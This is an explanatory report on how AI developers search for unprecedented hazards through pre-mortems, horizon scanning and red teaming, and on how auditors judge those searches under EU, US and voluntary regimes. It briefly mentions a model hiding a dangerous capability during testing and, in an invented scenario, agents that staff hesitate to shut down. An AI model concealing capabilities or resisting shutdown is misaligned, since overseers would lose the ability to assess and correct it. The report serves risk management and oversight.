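# Finding AI hazards that have no precedent, and auditing whether the search was real

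## Unprecedented hazards, risk registers and what auditors are asked to judge

A risk register is the list an organisation keeps of the risks it has identified, with an owner, a rating and controls for each. In an industry with a long history, most entries come from investigations of past failures. Companies that develop advanced AI cannot rely on experience as much, because some of the harms that worry them most have never happened. They have to search for hazards that have no precedent, and someone else, usually an auditor or a regulator, then has to judge whether the search was real.

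### Hazards, risks and register entries

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards that define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

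This section uses *hazard* in the safety sense, to mean a source of potential harm, such as a capability, a behaviour or a way of deploying a system. A *risk* is the harm a hazard might cause, weighed by how likely and how severe that harm would be. Each register entry records one risk, the person responsible for it, its rating and its controls. A hazard raised in an exercise remains a *candidate hazard* until the organisation accepts it into the register or rejects it.

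The company in this example and all its figures are invented. A developer is about to let several hundred AI coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, work unattended on its infrastructure. Before the agents start, its staff have to decide what belongs in the risk register.

Some of the hazards they should worry about will be *unprecedented*, meaning there are no past incidents from which to judge their likelihood or form. These are of two kinds. Researchers have foreseen the first kind in theory, often in detail, but no one has seen it happen. The standard example is full loss of control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the safety rules in the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, the term covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A large literature describes how that might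 happen, and a company can put it in a risk register today.

There are other hazards that nobody has described. No one can give a current example, since giving one would describe it, but there are many past examples. Chlorofluorocarbons came into use around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and chemists did not work out until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. A risk register from the 1950s could not have listed that hazard, even if the people who wrote it were honest.

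Which of the two kinds a hazard belongs to depends on who is looking. A few academics may know about a hazard that is missing from a company's register because nobody at the company has read the paper describing it. To the company, the hazard is effectively undescribed, though reading more widely takes much less work than discovering a hazard.

### Why incident records cannot fill the register

A database of past incidents is an obvious place to look for hazards. It will show zero cases of a foreseen hazard that has never occurred, but that zero is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a kind of accident has never happened in *n* deployments, each with the same chance *p* of it. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. With fifty deployments, that probability falls below 5% only once *p* exceeds about 5.8%. Fifty deployments without an accident are therefore still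 compatible with an accident rate of about one in seventeen, which would be intolerable for a catastrophe.

Even this calculation overstates how much we can infer from the record, because it treats all deployments as samples from the same distribution. The next model will have capabilities that the last one lacked, and several hundred agents working together differ from one agent working alone.

Nobody can calculate the risk of a hazard that has not been described, because nobody knows what to count. People who compile incident databases also have to file events under existing headings. An early sign of a new hazard is likely to be filed under the closest one, or to go unreported because it did no harm.

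Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give further reasons not to wait for experience. Older high-risk industries such as aviation built up their safety practices by learning from successive accidents, but some AI harms might be irreversible or global, which would leave no second attempt. Capabilities can also improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide a dangerous capability during testing, in which case a clean test record would not show that the capability is absent.

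Incident records can still suggest analogies, and a near miss may be the first sign of a larger problem. But the EU Code lists historical incident data as only one of eight methods for gathering background information. Others include forecasting, literature reviews and expert panels.

### Design, operation and the four kinds of evidence

An auditor tests a procedure's design separately from its operation. The design is sound if the procedure would do its job when carried out as written. The procedure operated if people carried it out that way over the period under audit. Either can fail without the other. A company might have a sound rule that outsiders must attend every hazard workshop, but never invite any. Or it might follow its rule exactly, but the rule is weak because it counts immediate colleagues as outsiders.

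The same distinction appears in the EU Code. Once a model is on the market, signatories must reassess their safety framework, the document that sets out how they manage severe risks, at least every twelve months. They must examine both its *adequacy*, meaning whether the processes suit the risks, and their *adherence* to it, including any departures and the reasons for them.

Searching for hazards is harder to audit than most procedures. When a manager must approve each invoice, the approval is the control, and an auditor can count approvals. But a hazard workshop can be held on schedule, with the right people and neat minutes, even though the launch date is already settled and no one intends to change the register. Such a workshop is a *ritual exercise*, meaning one held for the record whose results had no real chance of changing the register. It would pass a check that only confirmed the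 workshop took place. The auditor cannot judge by results alone either, because a careful search that found nothing and no search at all would both leave the register with no new entries.

Auditors have four ways of gathering evidence:

- **Asking**: they interview the people involved.
- **Observing**: they watch people do the work.
- **Inspecting records**: they read minutes, drafts, messages and logs.
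- **Reperforming**: they, or an independent team, repeat the work and compare results.

Asking people takes the least effort of any way to gather audit evidence, but financial auditors have long held that it cannot by itself support a conclusion that a control works. The people who know most about an exercise usually ran it, so they have a stake in the answer. They may also describe the written procedure when asked what happened on a particular occasion. Even an honest participant can report that the discussion felt open without knowing whether management would have accepted an awkward finding.

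The other kinds of evidence have their own weaknesses. People behave better when an auditor is watching, and they can write records after the event. Reperformance is expensive, and two competent teams looking for new hazards will seldom produce the same list. Auditors therefore combine several kinds of evidence, and the combination depends on the claim they are testing.

### What developers must do and who will check

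The EU has the most detailed duties. Its AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this category meant models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

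According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that signs can show compliance with the EU AI Act by adhering to it. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

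The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the most advanced, since 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported it would. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, about three weeks later.

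Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To identify others, they list risks that could stem from the model under five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole). They take into account background information, what they know about the model, and incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and sources of each listed risk and decide which are systemic. The possible sources in the Code's appendix include a model's interactions with other AI systems and the degree of human oversight, both of which are directly relevant to several hundred unattended agents.

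Measure 3.2, on model evaluations, comes closest to requiring a search for hazards nobody has described. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, with a view to finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". However, this duty belongs to the commitment on *analysing* risks that the company has already identified, and the stated purpose of the testing is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk" in question. A company could read that narrowly and test only for risks in its existing categories.

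The broader reading seems better, because Measure 2.1 obliges signatories to take account of relevant information about the model when they compile their list, and that includes surprising test results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the whole process as a cycle that providers repeat until every identified risk is acceptable, so they at least have a way to add a surprise to the list. Companies can find wording for this in METR (2025), where the non-profit, which evaluates AI models, includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and properties in its example of a framework written to fit the Code.

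The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office a report, before placing a model on the market, that describes how they identified risks and what they found. They must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and supply them if the office asks, but they don't have to compile that material until then. Rejecting a candidate hazard could well count as a key decision, but the measure doesn't mention rejected hazards.

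Measure 8.1 has signatories allocate four responsibilities within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this measure, on the ground that companies most need clarification there, and includes a detailed checklist. Assurance, the auditor's part, means reporting to the board or a similar independent body on whether the company's risk processes are adequate, with support from an internal audit function and, where appropriate, from outside the company.

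American duties rest more on publication. California's SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues summarise it, requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to risk, including for models they use only internally. The invented developer, if large enough, would therefore be covered even though its agents are used only in-house. Fines run up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A slightly perverse consequence is that a company that promises very little about novel hazards has few commitments on them to violate.

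New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Incident reports come too late for a hazard with no precedent. Illinois has gone further on auditing. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

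Outside auditors may arrive sooner through an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which the Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date.

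Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. Their brief is also loose enough that an auditor could monitor model safety in good faith for a year without opening a risk register.

### What companies have promised about novel risks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They meant the criteria more as an aspiration than as a description of what AI companies already do. The overall median was 18%, and the highest score was Anthropic's 34%.

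Every company scored between 0 and 10% on identifying novel risks. On the study's scale, 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the matter and 10% means that it only acknowledges it. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, indicated that red teaming (adversarial testing of a model) might turn up new risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process explicitly aimed at finding new categories of risk. No company scored above 10% on feeding red-teaming results back into its risk models, either. This second gap matters more for risk registers, because a finding can't change a register if it isn't passed on.

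According to the study, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. But it would find hardly any practices to copy for novel risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared five companies' frameworks with the Code. It found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. On unknown risks, it found mostly general statements. Google DeepMind committed to keep assessing whether other domains might hold severe risks. OpenAI mentioned red teaming and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), but as ways to find unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats across its systems. Anthropic's policy specified no step before deployment for identifying new risk domains, and xAI's had no explicit process for this either.

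Meta is the exception. Under its framework, Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, and designs new assessments if it finds any. This is the clearest promise from any of the five companies, which is odd because Meta is the only one that did not sign the Code.

It is also hard to reconcile with the SaferAI scores, which put Meta at 10% or below, like every other company. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI built its criterion around open-ended red teaming, so a promise of workshops earned little credit. But Stelling and colleagues write that the companies offered no alternative process, and the institute's reading of Meta's framework looks fairer. A score near zero on this criterion is good evidence that companies have not committed to open-ended testing, but weaker evidence that they have committed to nothing.

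Both groups read companies' published commitments and did not examine their practice, so they could underrate or overrate a company. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but SaferAI gave no credit for research outside the framework, since it might have been a single experiment. Conversely, xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests. Stelling and colleagues concede that, without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong practice and thin paperwork from one with weak practice and thorough paperwork.

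Both comparisons used version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so neither comparison shows what the company now promises about novel risks. An auditor should start from the framework in force during the period under audit. Signatories of the Code must attach a changelog to each update, with reasons, so auditors should be able to see whether a promise to look for new hazards has been added or removed.

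### Five techniques for five kinds of ignorance

The rules give developers considerable freedom over method, so their choice of exercise matters a lot. In a *pre-mortem*, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains how. *Horizon scanning* is a repeated, organised search of outside sources for early signs of change. In a *scenario workshop*, participants work through how a described future or sequence of events could lead to harm. *Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements while limiting the experts' influence on one another. *Open-ended red teaming* is adversarial testing of a system in which testers are not limited to risk categories chosen beforehand.

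These methods have different limits, so a company that uses only one will miss predictable kinds of hazards. A panel of experts can estimate a hazard's probability only after someone has described it well enough to write a question about it, and testers cannot probe a system that does not yet exist.

| Technique | What it takes as input | Which kind of ignorance it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | A specific plan, and what the people working on it know | Hazards that someone on the team suspects but has not voiced |
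| Horizon scanning | Research, incident reports, news and other outside sources | Hazards that people elsewhere have described or glimpsed and the company has not noticed |
| Scenario workshop | A described future or chain of events, and participants from different fields | How familiar conditions could combine into a harm that nobody has traced through |
| Structured expert elicitation | Precisely worded questions and a panel of experts | How likely or severe a foreseen hazard is when there is no record to count from |
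| Open-ended red teaming | A working system, access to it and testers' time | Behaviour of the system that nobody has described |

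## Running a pre-mortem

People often know of a weakness in a plan but keep quiet because raising it would look disloyal or the decision already seems final. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem to get people to write down such weaknesses while the plan can still be changed. He described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a two-page *Harvard Business Review* article, and most later guides vary only the details.

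### The five steps

A session begins with a briefing, since people can't explain the failure of a plan they don't know. Contractors at American nuclear sites took up the method soon after Klein's article appeared. In *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), their association, EFCOG, advises extending the briefing past construction into early operation, so that it covers problems of everyday use. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is likely to challenge its assumptions.

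The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Because the failure is a given, anyone who explains it is doing the task rather than attacking the plan. In an ordinary review, people ask what *might* go wrong, and a colleague can always reply that it probably won't. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* gives an earlier version from Klein's 2003 book, in which the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a total, embarrassing disaster, but not what caused it.

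Everyone now writes down, alone and in silence, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. Klein allows a few minutes for this. At the Savannah River nuclear site it can take up to twenty, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the group are still writing. The silence stops the most talkative people from steering everyone else. Groups also tend to talk about what they all know already, so writing first helps by getting facts that only one person knows onto paper before the discussion starts.

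Next, people take turns reading out one reason each until they have used up every list, while someone writes the reasons where everyone can see them. EFCOG points out that if the first person read out a whole list, it might include everything the next person had written, and the exercise would no longer feel like shared work. McDermott (2023), who attended a class Klein taught in 2022, adds that the leader should accept only new answers.

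The last step is to revise the plan. In Klein's version, the project manager looks through the list afterwards for ways to strengthen the plan. At Savannah River, the whole group works out a response to each risk before leaving, and sessions average about three hours. The Savannah River practice suits a risk register better, because in Klein's version someone heavily invested in the plan decides alone how to respond to criticisms of it.

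Pre-mortems are good at bringing out what team members already know but haven't said. In one of Klein's cases, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

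### Choices for the organiser

The organiser has to decide how specific the imagined failure should be. EFCOG's facilitators describe a project that is far over budget, long overdue and facing lawsuits. That works for construction, but in a search for hazards it would draw people towards cost and delay. MITRE (2018), an American research non-profit, asks participants to describe the outcomes of the failure in vivid detail before they list its causes. This gives them something concrete to explain, though a group that settles on one disaster may explain only that one. For hazards, a reasonable compromise is to fix the scale of the harm and leave its form and cause open.

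Guides seem to disagree about the leader's role. Klein has the project manager read first, and McKinsey describes a case in which the project leader did so to show that candour was welcome. Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. An organiser can follow both pieces of advice by having a neutral facilitator call on the manager first. This is still risky, because a timid first item could lead others to hold back when their turn comes, even though they have already written their own items. If the organiser doubts that the manager will be candid, it is safer for the manager to read last.

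In Klein's procedure, people read out their own reasons, so everyone knows who raised each one. A facilitator could collect unsigned slips instead. That protects a junior engineer who thinks the launch date is reckless, but nobody can ask the writer to explain an unclear slip. Writers also lose the credit for spotting a problem, which Klein counts among the benefits. In a small team, people will know who wrote the slip about the backup server even if it's unsigned. No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods. A sensible compromise is to collect unsigned slips before anyone speaks, read them all out and let writers claim their own if they wish.

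The most important choice in a pre-mortem is when to hold it. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017) places the exercise after the team has developed its plan and before launch. EFCOG prefers it early, when criticism causes less guilt and the team has not yet committed to anything irreversible. Koller and Lovallo, however, hold it after the decision to proceed, and say that it isn't meant to change that decision. They are right that people speak more freely when they aren't threatening the project. But for several hundred unattended coding agents, the most important finding might be that they shouldn't start yet, and holding the pre-mortem after the decision rules that finding out.

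Even a pre-mortem held earlier may not stop a bad plan. *The Premortem* (Adam Smith, Esq., 2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem on a plan about to be adopted would generally lead to useful tweaks but not to abandoning the plan.

### What the experiments found

The most famous number about pre-mortems is in Klein's claim that "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened, improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This misstates the one piece of research he cited, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people who used prospective hindsight gave about 30% more reasons for the event than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

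The word "correctly" turns a finding about quantity into one about accuracy. The extra items on a list that is 30% longer could all be padding. Others have since repeated the error. EFCOG describes an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* makes a different claim, that people get "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes".

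In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the whole exercise. They asked 178 students, under five conditions, to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu pandemic. Collins reports that the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students had devised solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, but the experiment couldn't show whether the students had found the plan's real weaknesses. The rebound is also a little worrying, because a team could be reassured by fixes that nobody has tried.

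*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference in confidence between people working alone and people working in groups, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

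The study closest to the problem of unprecedented hazards is by Darrin Gallop, Christopher Willy and James Bischoff (2016). As Collins describes it, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which "black swans" (unexpected and potentially catastrophic risks) the original team had missed. A blinded panel of senior academics scored the teams' risks for creativity and plausibility and checked them against those black swans.

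In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the pre-mortem teams produced more risks that scored well on both measures, and they caught more of the black swans. The design is clever because it tests people on surprises that actually happened. But 101 people make at most 25 teams, or about a dozen per technique, and all of them worked on one case. Gallop reports in the abstract of his dissertation on the study that the pre-mortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it wasn't superior in all of them. Experienced engineers also know far more about how weapons upgrades fail than anyone yet knows about how large groups of AI agents fail.

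The evidence that pre-mortems change what people do is weaker. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a pilot and three preregistered studies in which a total of 2,345 people, working alone, predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. However, it also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

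These people were explaining their own failures, so they had a motive to look for causes elsewhere. Members of a team may be willing to blame one another, but Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, saw something similar in real teams. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, held pre-mortems early in a year-long project and listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons they gave, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

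The best evidence that pre-mortem results can at least reach a risk register comes from Savannah River, where EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems that had identified 1,232 risks. Projects entered 425 risks in their registers. Of these, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems, and the rest came from later reviews of each project activity. This doesn't show that pre-mortems find more risks than other methods would, because there was no comparison group and the pre-mortems came first, when the obvious risks had not yet been listed.

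### Pre-mortems and AI

*Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommended pre-mortems for AI projects and likened them to the wargames that defence agencies run. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of a pre-mortem on an AI deployment, though there is some evidence on related exercises.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people brainstormed about AI products, some with an AI assistant and some without. For a chatbot companion, the assisted teams produced 48% more items, including benefits and remedies, but 20% more risks (96 against 80). Raters judged these risks more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. The risks people thought of themselves were more systemic and longer-term, while the assistant mostly suggested risks related to the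 model's capabilities. One participant said that under time pressure the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions.

The assistant improved the quality of the results much less for a second product, which allocated kidneys for transplant. Coding agents on a company's own infrastructure are probably closer to this case, since the hazards depend on details that only the staff know. This is a good reason to let people finish writing before anyone consults a model, as many participants preferred.

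Individuals using a tool that suggests harms show much the same pattern. *Farsight* (2024) found that people could list 2.4 more harms on their own after using the tool, or 3.0 more after using a simpler version, but the average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change.

A company could also have a language model do the whole exercise. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model to assume that a consensus forecast was badly wrong, and to explain the error twice, once as if the forecast had been too high and once as if it had been too low. Risk managers could do the same with the ratings in a register, but this may not make the ratings more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found no significant gain in accuracy from a prompt that combined scenario analysis with a pre-mortem. Newer models may do better, and listing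 hazards is a different task from forecasting.

### Eight people and 22 candidate hazards

In the invented example, the developer gathers eight people before it has decided whether to launch. The facilitator tells them that the agents have been running for some time, that the deployment has ended in disaster and that the company has shut it down. They write in silence, read their slips out in turn and merge the duplicates, which leaves 22 candidate hazards. Here are three of them:

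| Slip as written | Candidate hazard after discussion |
|---|---|
| "Agents approved each other's code" | Company rules require a second reviewer for each change, and another agent counts as one. The agents all run on the same model, so they miss the same flaw and spread it across many systems. |
| "Bad note in the shared file" | Agents leave notes for one another. One of them wrongly records that backups are unnecessary, and hundreds of others act on the note before a person reads it. |
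| "We lost control" | Staff delay shutting the agents down because the agents now do the routine repairs that keep the infrastructure running, and nobody has practised working without them. Damage spreads in the meantime. |

The third slip, "we lost control", is too vague to rate or to design a control for, so the facilitator asks its writer what the agents did, what access they had, who suffered and why nobody stopped them. The writer, who looks after the servers, can answer only the last question, and says staff would have been afraid to switch the agents off. That points to a cause the company can address by rehearsing a shutdown before launch.

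Govers and colleagues gave their teams a similar standard, that another developer should be able to understand a risk without help and see what to do about it. They explained that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a chatbot, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough.

The facilitator should keep each original slip beside the new wording, because editing can easily soften a complaint. "Management ignored our warnings" can become "communication problems" without anyone intending to hide anything. All 22 candidates then go forward for a decision, including those the group finds far-fetched. The number itself means little, since sessions at Savannah River produced between 11 and 60 risks.

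### How the exercise fails

The most common result of a lazy session is probably a list of generic causes. McDermott advises pushing people beyond "budget, time, or management". An auditor can check for this by covering up the project's name and asking whether the list would fit any other project. If the list names no system, permission or team, the briefing probably lacked detail or the facilitator accepted the first answers. Identical items in successive pre-mortems are also a bad sign, unless the company still has the same unsolved problem.

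Lists can also fill up with outside causes, as the experiments by Gandhi and colleagues suggest. People blame hackers, suppliers or regulators, then leave the response blank or promise only to monitor the situation. An attack from outside can be a serious hazard, so the Alliance for Decision Education's advice to discard causes people can't control is bad advice for a hazard register. It is better to ask which of the company's own choices left it exposed. The developer can't stop criminals from planting malicious code in public software packages, but it can decide whether agents may install those packages without a person's approval.

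A leader who sets the wrong tone is harder to detect, because the finished list may look sensible. The best evidence is a difference between the slips and the list. If three people wrote that the launch date was too early and the list doesn't mention the date, either they were afraid to say so when their turn came or someone removed the point afterwards. The order in which people read out their items is also evidence. If the manager went first with a mild item and seven more like it followed, the others were probably following the manager's lead. If the organiser threw the slips away, the auditor can only ask the participants what they wrote, and they may not answer candidly because the manager may well decide their next promotion.

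## Horizon scanning for early signs of new hazards

Horizon scanning looks beyond the team that a pre-mortem relies on. The conservation scientist William Sutherland took it up partly because of biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a programme in 2006 to introduce them, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) that conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harms, which they might have foreseen if they had been looking.

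Sutherland's group ran its first global scan in 2009 and has repeated it every year. The group publishes its scoring procedure, which researchers in other fields have adopted, so its scans are a good model for a company to follow.

### The scanning cycle

The organisers of a scan first choose sources, and participants collect *signals*, meaning early and often weak evidence of change. The organisers filter out duplicates and anything outside the scan's scope. Participants then score the remaining signals for novelty, plausibility and impact, discuss the highest-scoring ones and pass some of them on. In a company, these become candidate hazards. The cycle then repeats, and the organisers can drop sources that have produced nothing useful.

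*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes a recent round. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues, after consulting an estimated 700 people between them. They submitted 96 issues in total, which the organisers cut to 88 by removing six about current shifts in funding and merging two pairs of near-duplicates. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its potential impact over the next five to ten years. Because scorers tire, the organisers sent out the list in three different orders.

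The organisers then turned the scores into ranks and drew up a shortlist. An issue counted as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it, and three issues exceeded that threshold. Participants could ask to keep a well-known issue or bring back a low-ranked one, and they saved one issue this way. The organisers also replaced an issue that an earlier scan had covered.

That left 35 issues for a workshop. Beforehand, each participant looked into four or five issues that others had submitted. The group then discussed and rescored every issue, and the 15 with the highest median ranks made the published list. Sutherland and Ockendon put the annual budget at only £9,000 in 2019, though that presumably leaves out the participants' time.

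A company should change two parts of the procedure. The conservation scans look for issues that most experts haven't heard of, but a company needs to find hazards that are missing from its own register, even if they are well known elsewhere. A 55% rule would exclude a hazard that every engineer knows about but nobody has written down.

The other problem is that a single score does not show why an issue was rated low. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a score of 1 meant either that an issue was well known or that it was obscure and unlikely to matter much, so an auditor could not tell which the scorer had meant. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also used one score for plausibility, novelty and impact together, but it recorded separately whether each participant had heard of the issue, and it published the anonymised score sheets. Scoring plausibility, novelty and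 impact separately would be better still, because the record would then show why a signal failed.

### Choosing sources and contributors

Organisers can ask people for signals or have software collect them. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* compares the two. Software covers online sources systematically, but it depends on well-chosen keywords and returns a lot of material that someone has to filter. Experts can report things that are not yet online and spot issues too new to have established keywords. Language models can search by meaning, which makes them less dependent on keywords, but they still miss conversations that nobody wrote down, so a company probably needs both methods.

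A fixed list of sources makes successive scans comparable and lets an auditor check that someone read everything on it. But a new kind of hazard may first appear somewhere that isn't on the list. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators identifies world-leading legislation*, 18 experts searched social media, podcasts, news, government reports and recent research, and asked their colleagues. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research database PubMed, the most productive source for Spain's health technology scanning programme, supplied less than a quarter of the technologies the programme identified. A sensible arrangement is to keep a short fixed list and also accept signals from anywhere else.

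Good evidence supports letting outsiders submit signals. Five of the 15 issues on the 2026 conservation list came from people who were not on the panel, including one about the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind in Ukraine. The organisers have particularly struggled to find people who understand a wide range of new technologies. An AI developer would probably have plenty of technologists but few people who know how hospitals or power grids fail.

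Organisers found that participants had used generative AI to prepare two submissions to the 2026 scan. The organisers gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases are little evidence of the quality of AI-written signals, but a company should record which signals a model wrote, because staff at an AI developer are likely to submit many more of them.

The organisers should make all submitted signals about equally specific before anyone scores them. According to *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, very broad issues typically outscore specific ones because they include many smaller ones. Yet Sutherland and Ockendon find that the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. In an AI company's scan, "multi-agent risk" would probably score well even though it is too broad for anyone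 to design a control for it.

The conservation scans are annual, which is too slow for a company whose models change several times a year. A quarterly scan seems a reasonable minimum, with an extra one after a serious incident elsewhere.

### How often scans are right

*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) searched the scientific literature and news media for the 15 topics from the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects, and three had not emerged.

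This is a good record, but the organisers assessed their own scan. The review also started from the topics on the list, so it doesn't show how many important developments the scan missed. Reviewers can also be generous in judging whether a topic has "emerged", especially if the topic is vague, because something will usually happen that seems to confirm it. The 2026 scan looks back at six issues from 2016 and reports that one of them, artificial superintelligence, has developed rapidly, but the evidence is mostly about conservationists using AI for jobs such as identifying species.

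Health researchers have measured misses as well as hits. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, tested the main British early-warning system for health technology as if it were a diagnostic test. They compared its predictions with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
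| Share of high-impact technologies that the system had flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Share of other technologies that it had correctly left unflagged | 73% | 64–80% |
| Share of flagged technologies that proved to have a high impact | 14% | 6–30% |
| Share of unflagged technologies that proved not to | 98% | 92–99% |

Back-calculating from these figures suggests a sample of about 120 technologies, seven of which had a high impact. The system would have flagged five of the seven, along with about 31 others. The 98% is less impressive given that about 94% of the technologies did not have a high impact.

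A search for hazards may still be worthwhile if it produces about six false alarms for each hit, because missing a hazard could do far more harm than discussing a false alarm. An auditor should therefore not criticise a scan just because most of its candidates turn out not to be hazards, and should be more suspicious if every candidate ends up in the register.

Simpson and colleagues add that early warnings can reduce a technology's impact, since their main purpose is to help control its adoption. Likewise, if a company acts on a signal of a hazard and prevents the harm, the signal will later look like a false alarm. The study also tested only predictions the system had made, so it provides no evidence about technologies the system missed.

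The Spanish programme identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of its main sources, 31% of the technologies later had a full assessment, in each case three years after the programme identified them. That is useful notice, but a full assessment shows only that officials thought a technology worth examining.

### A public list of signals

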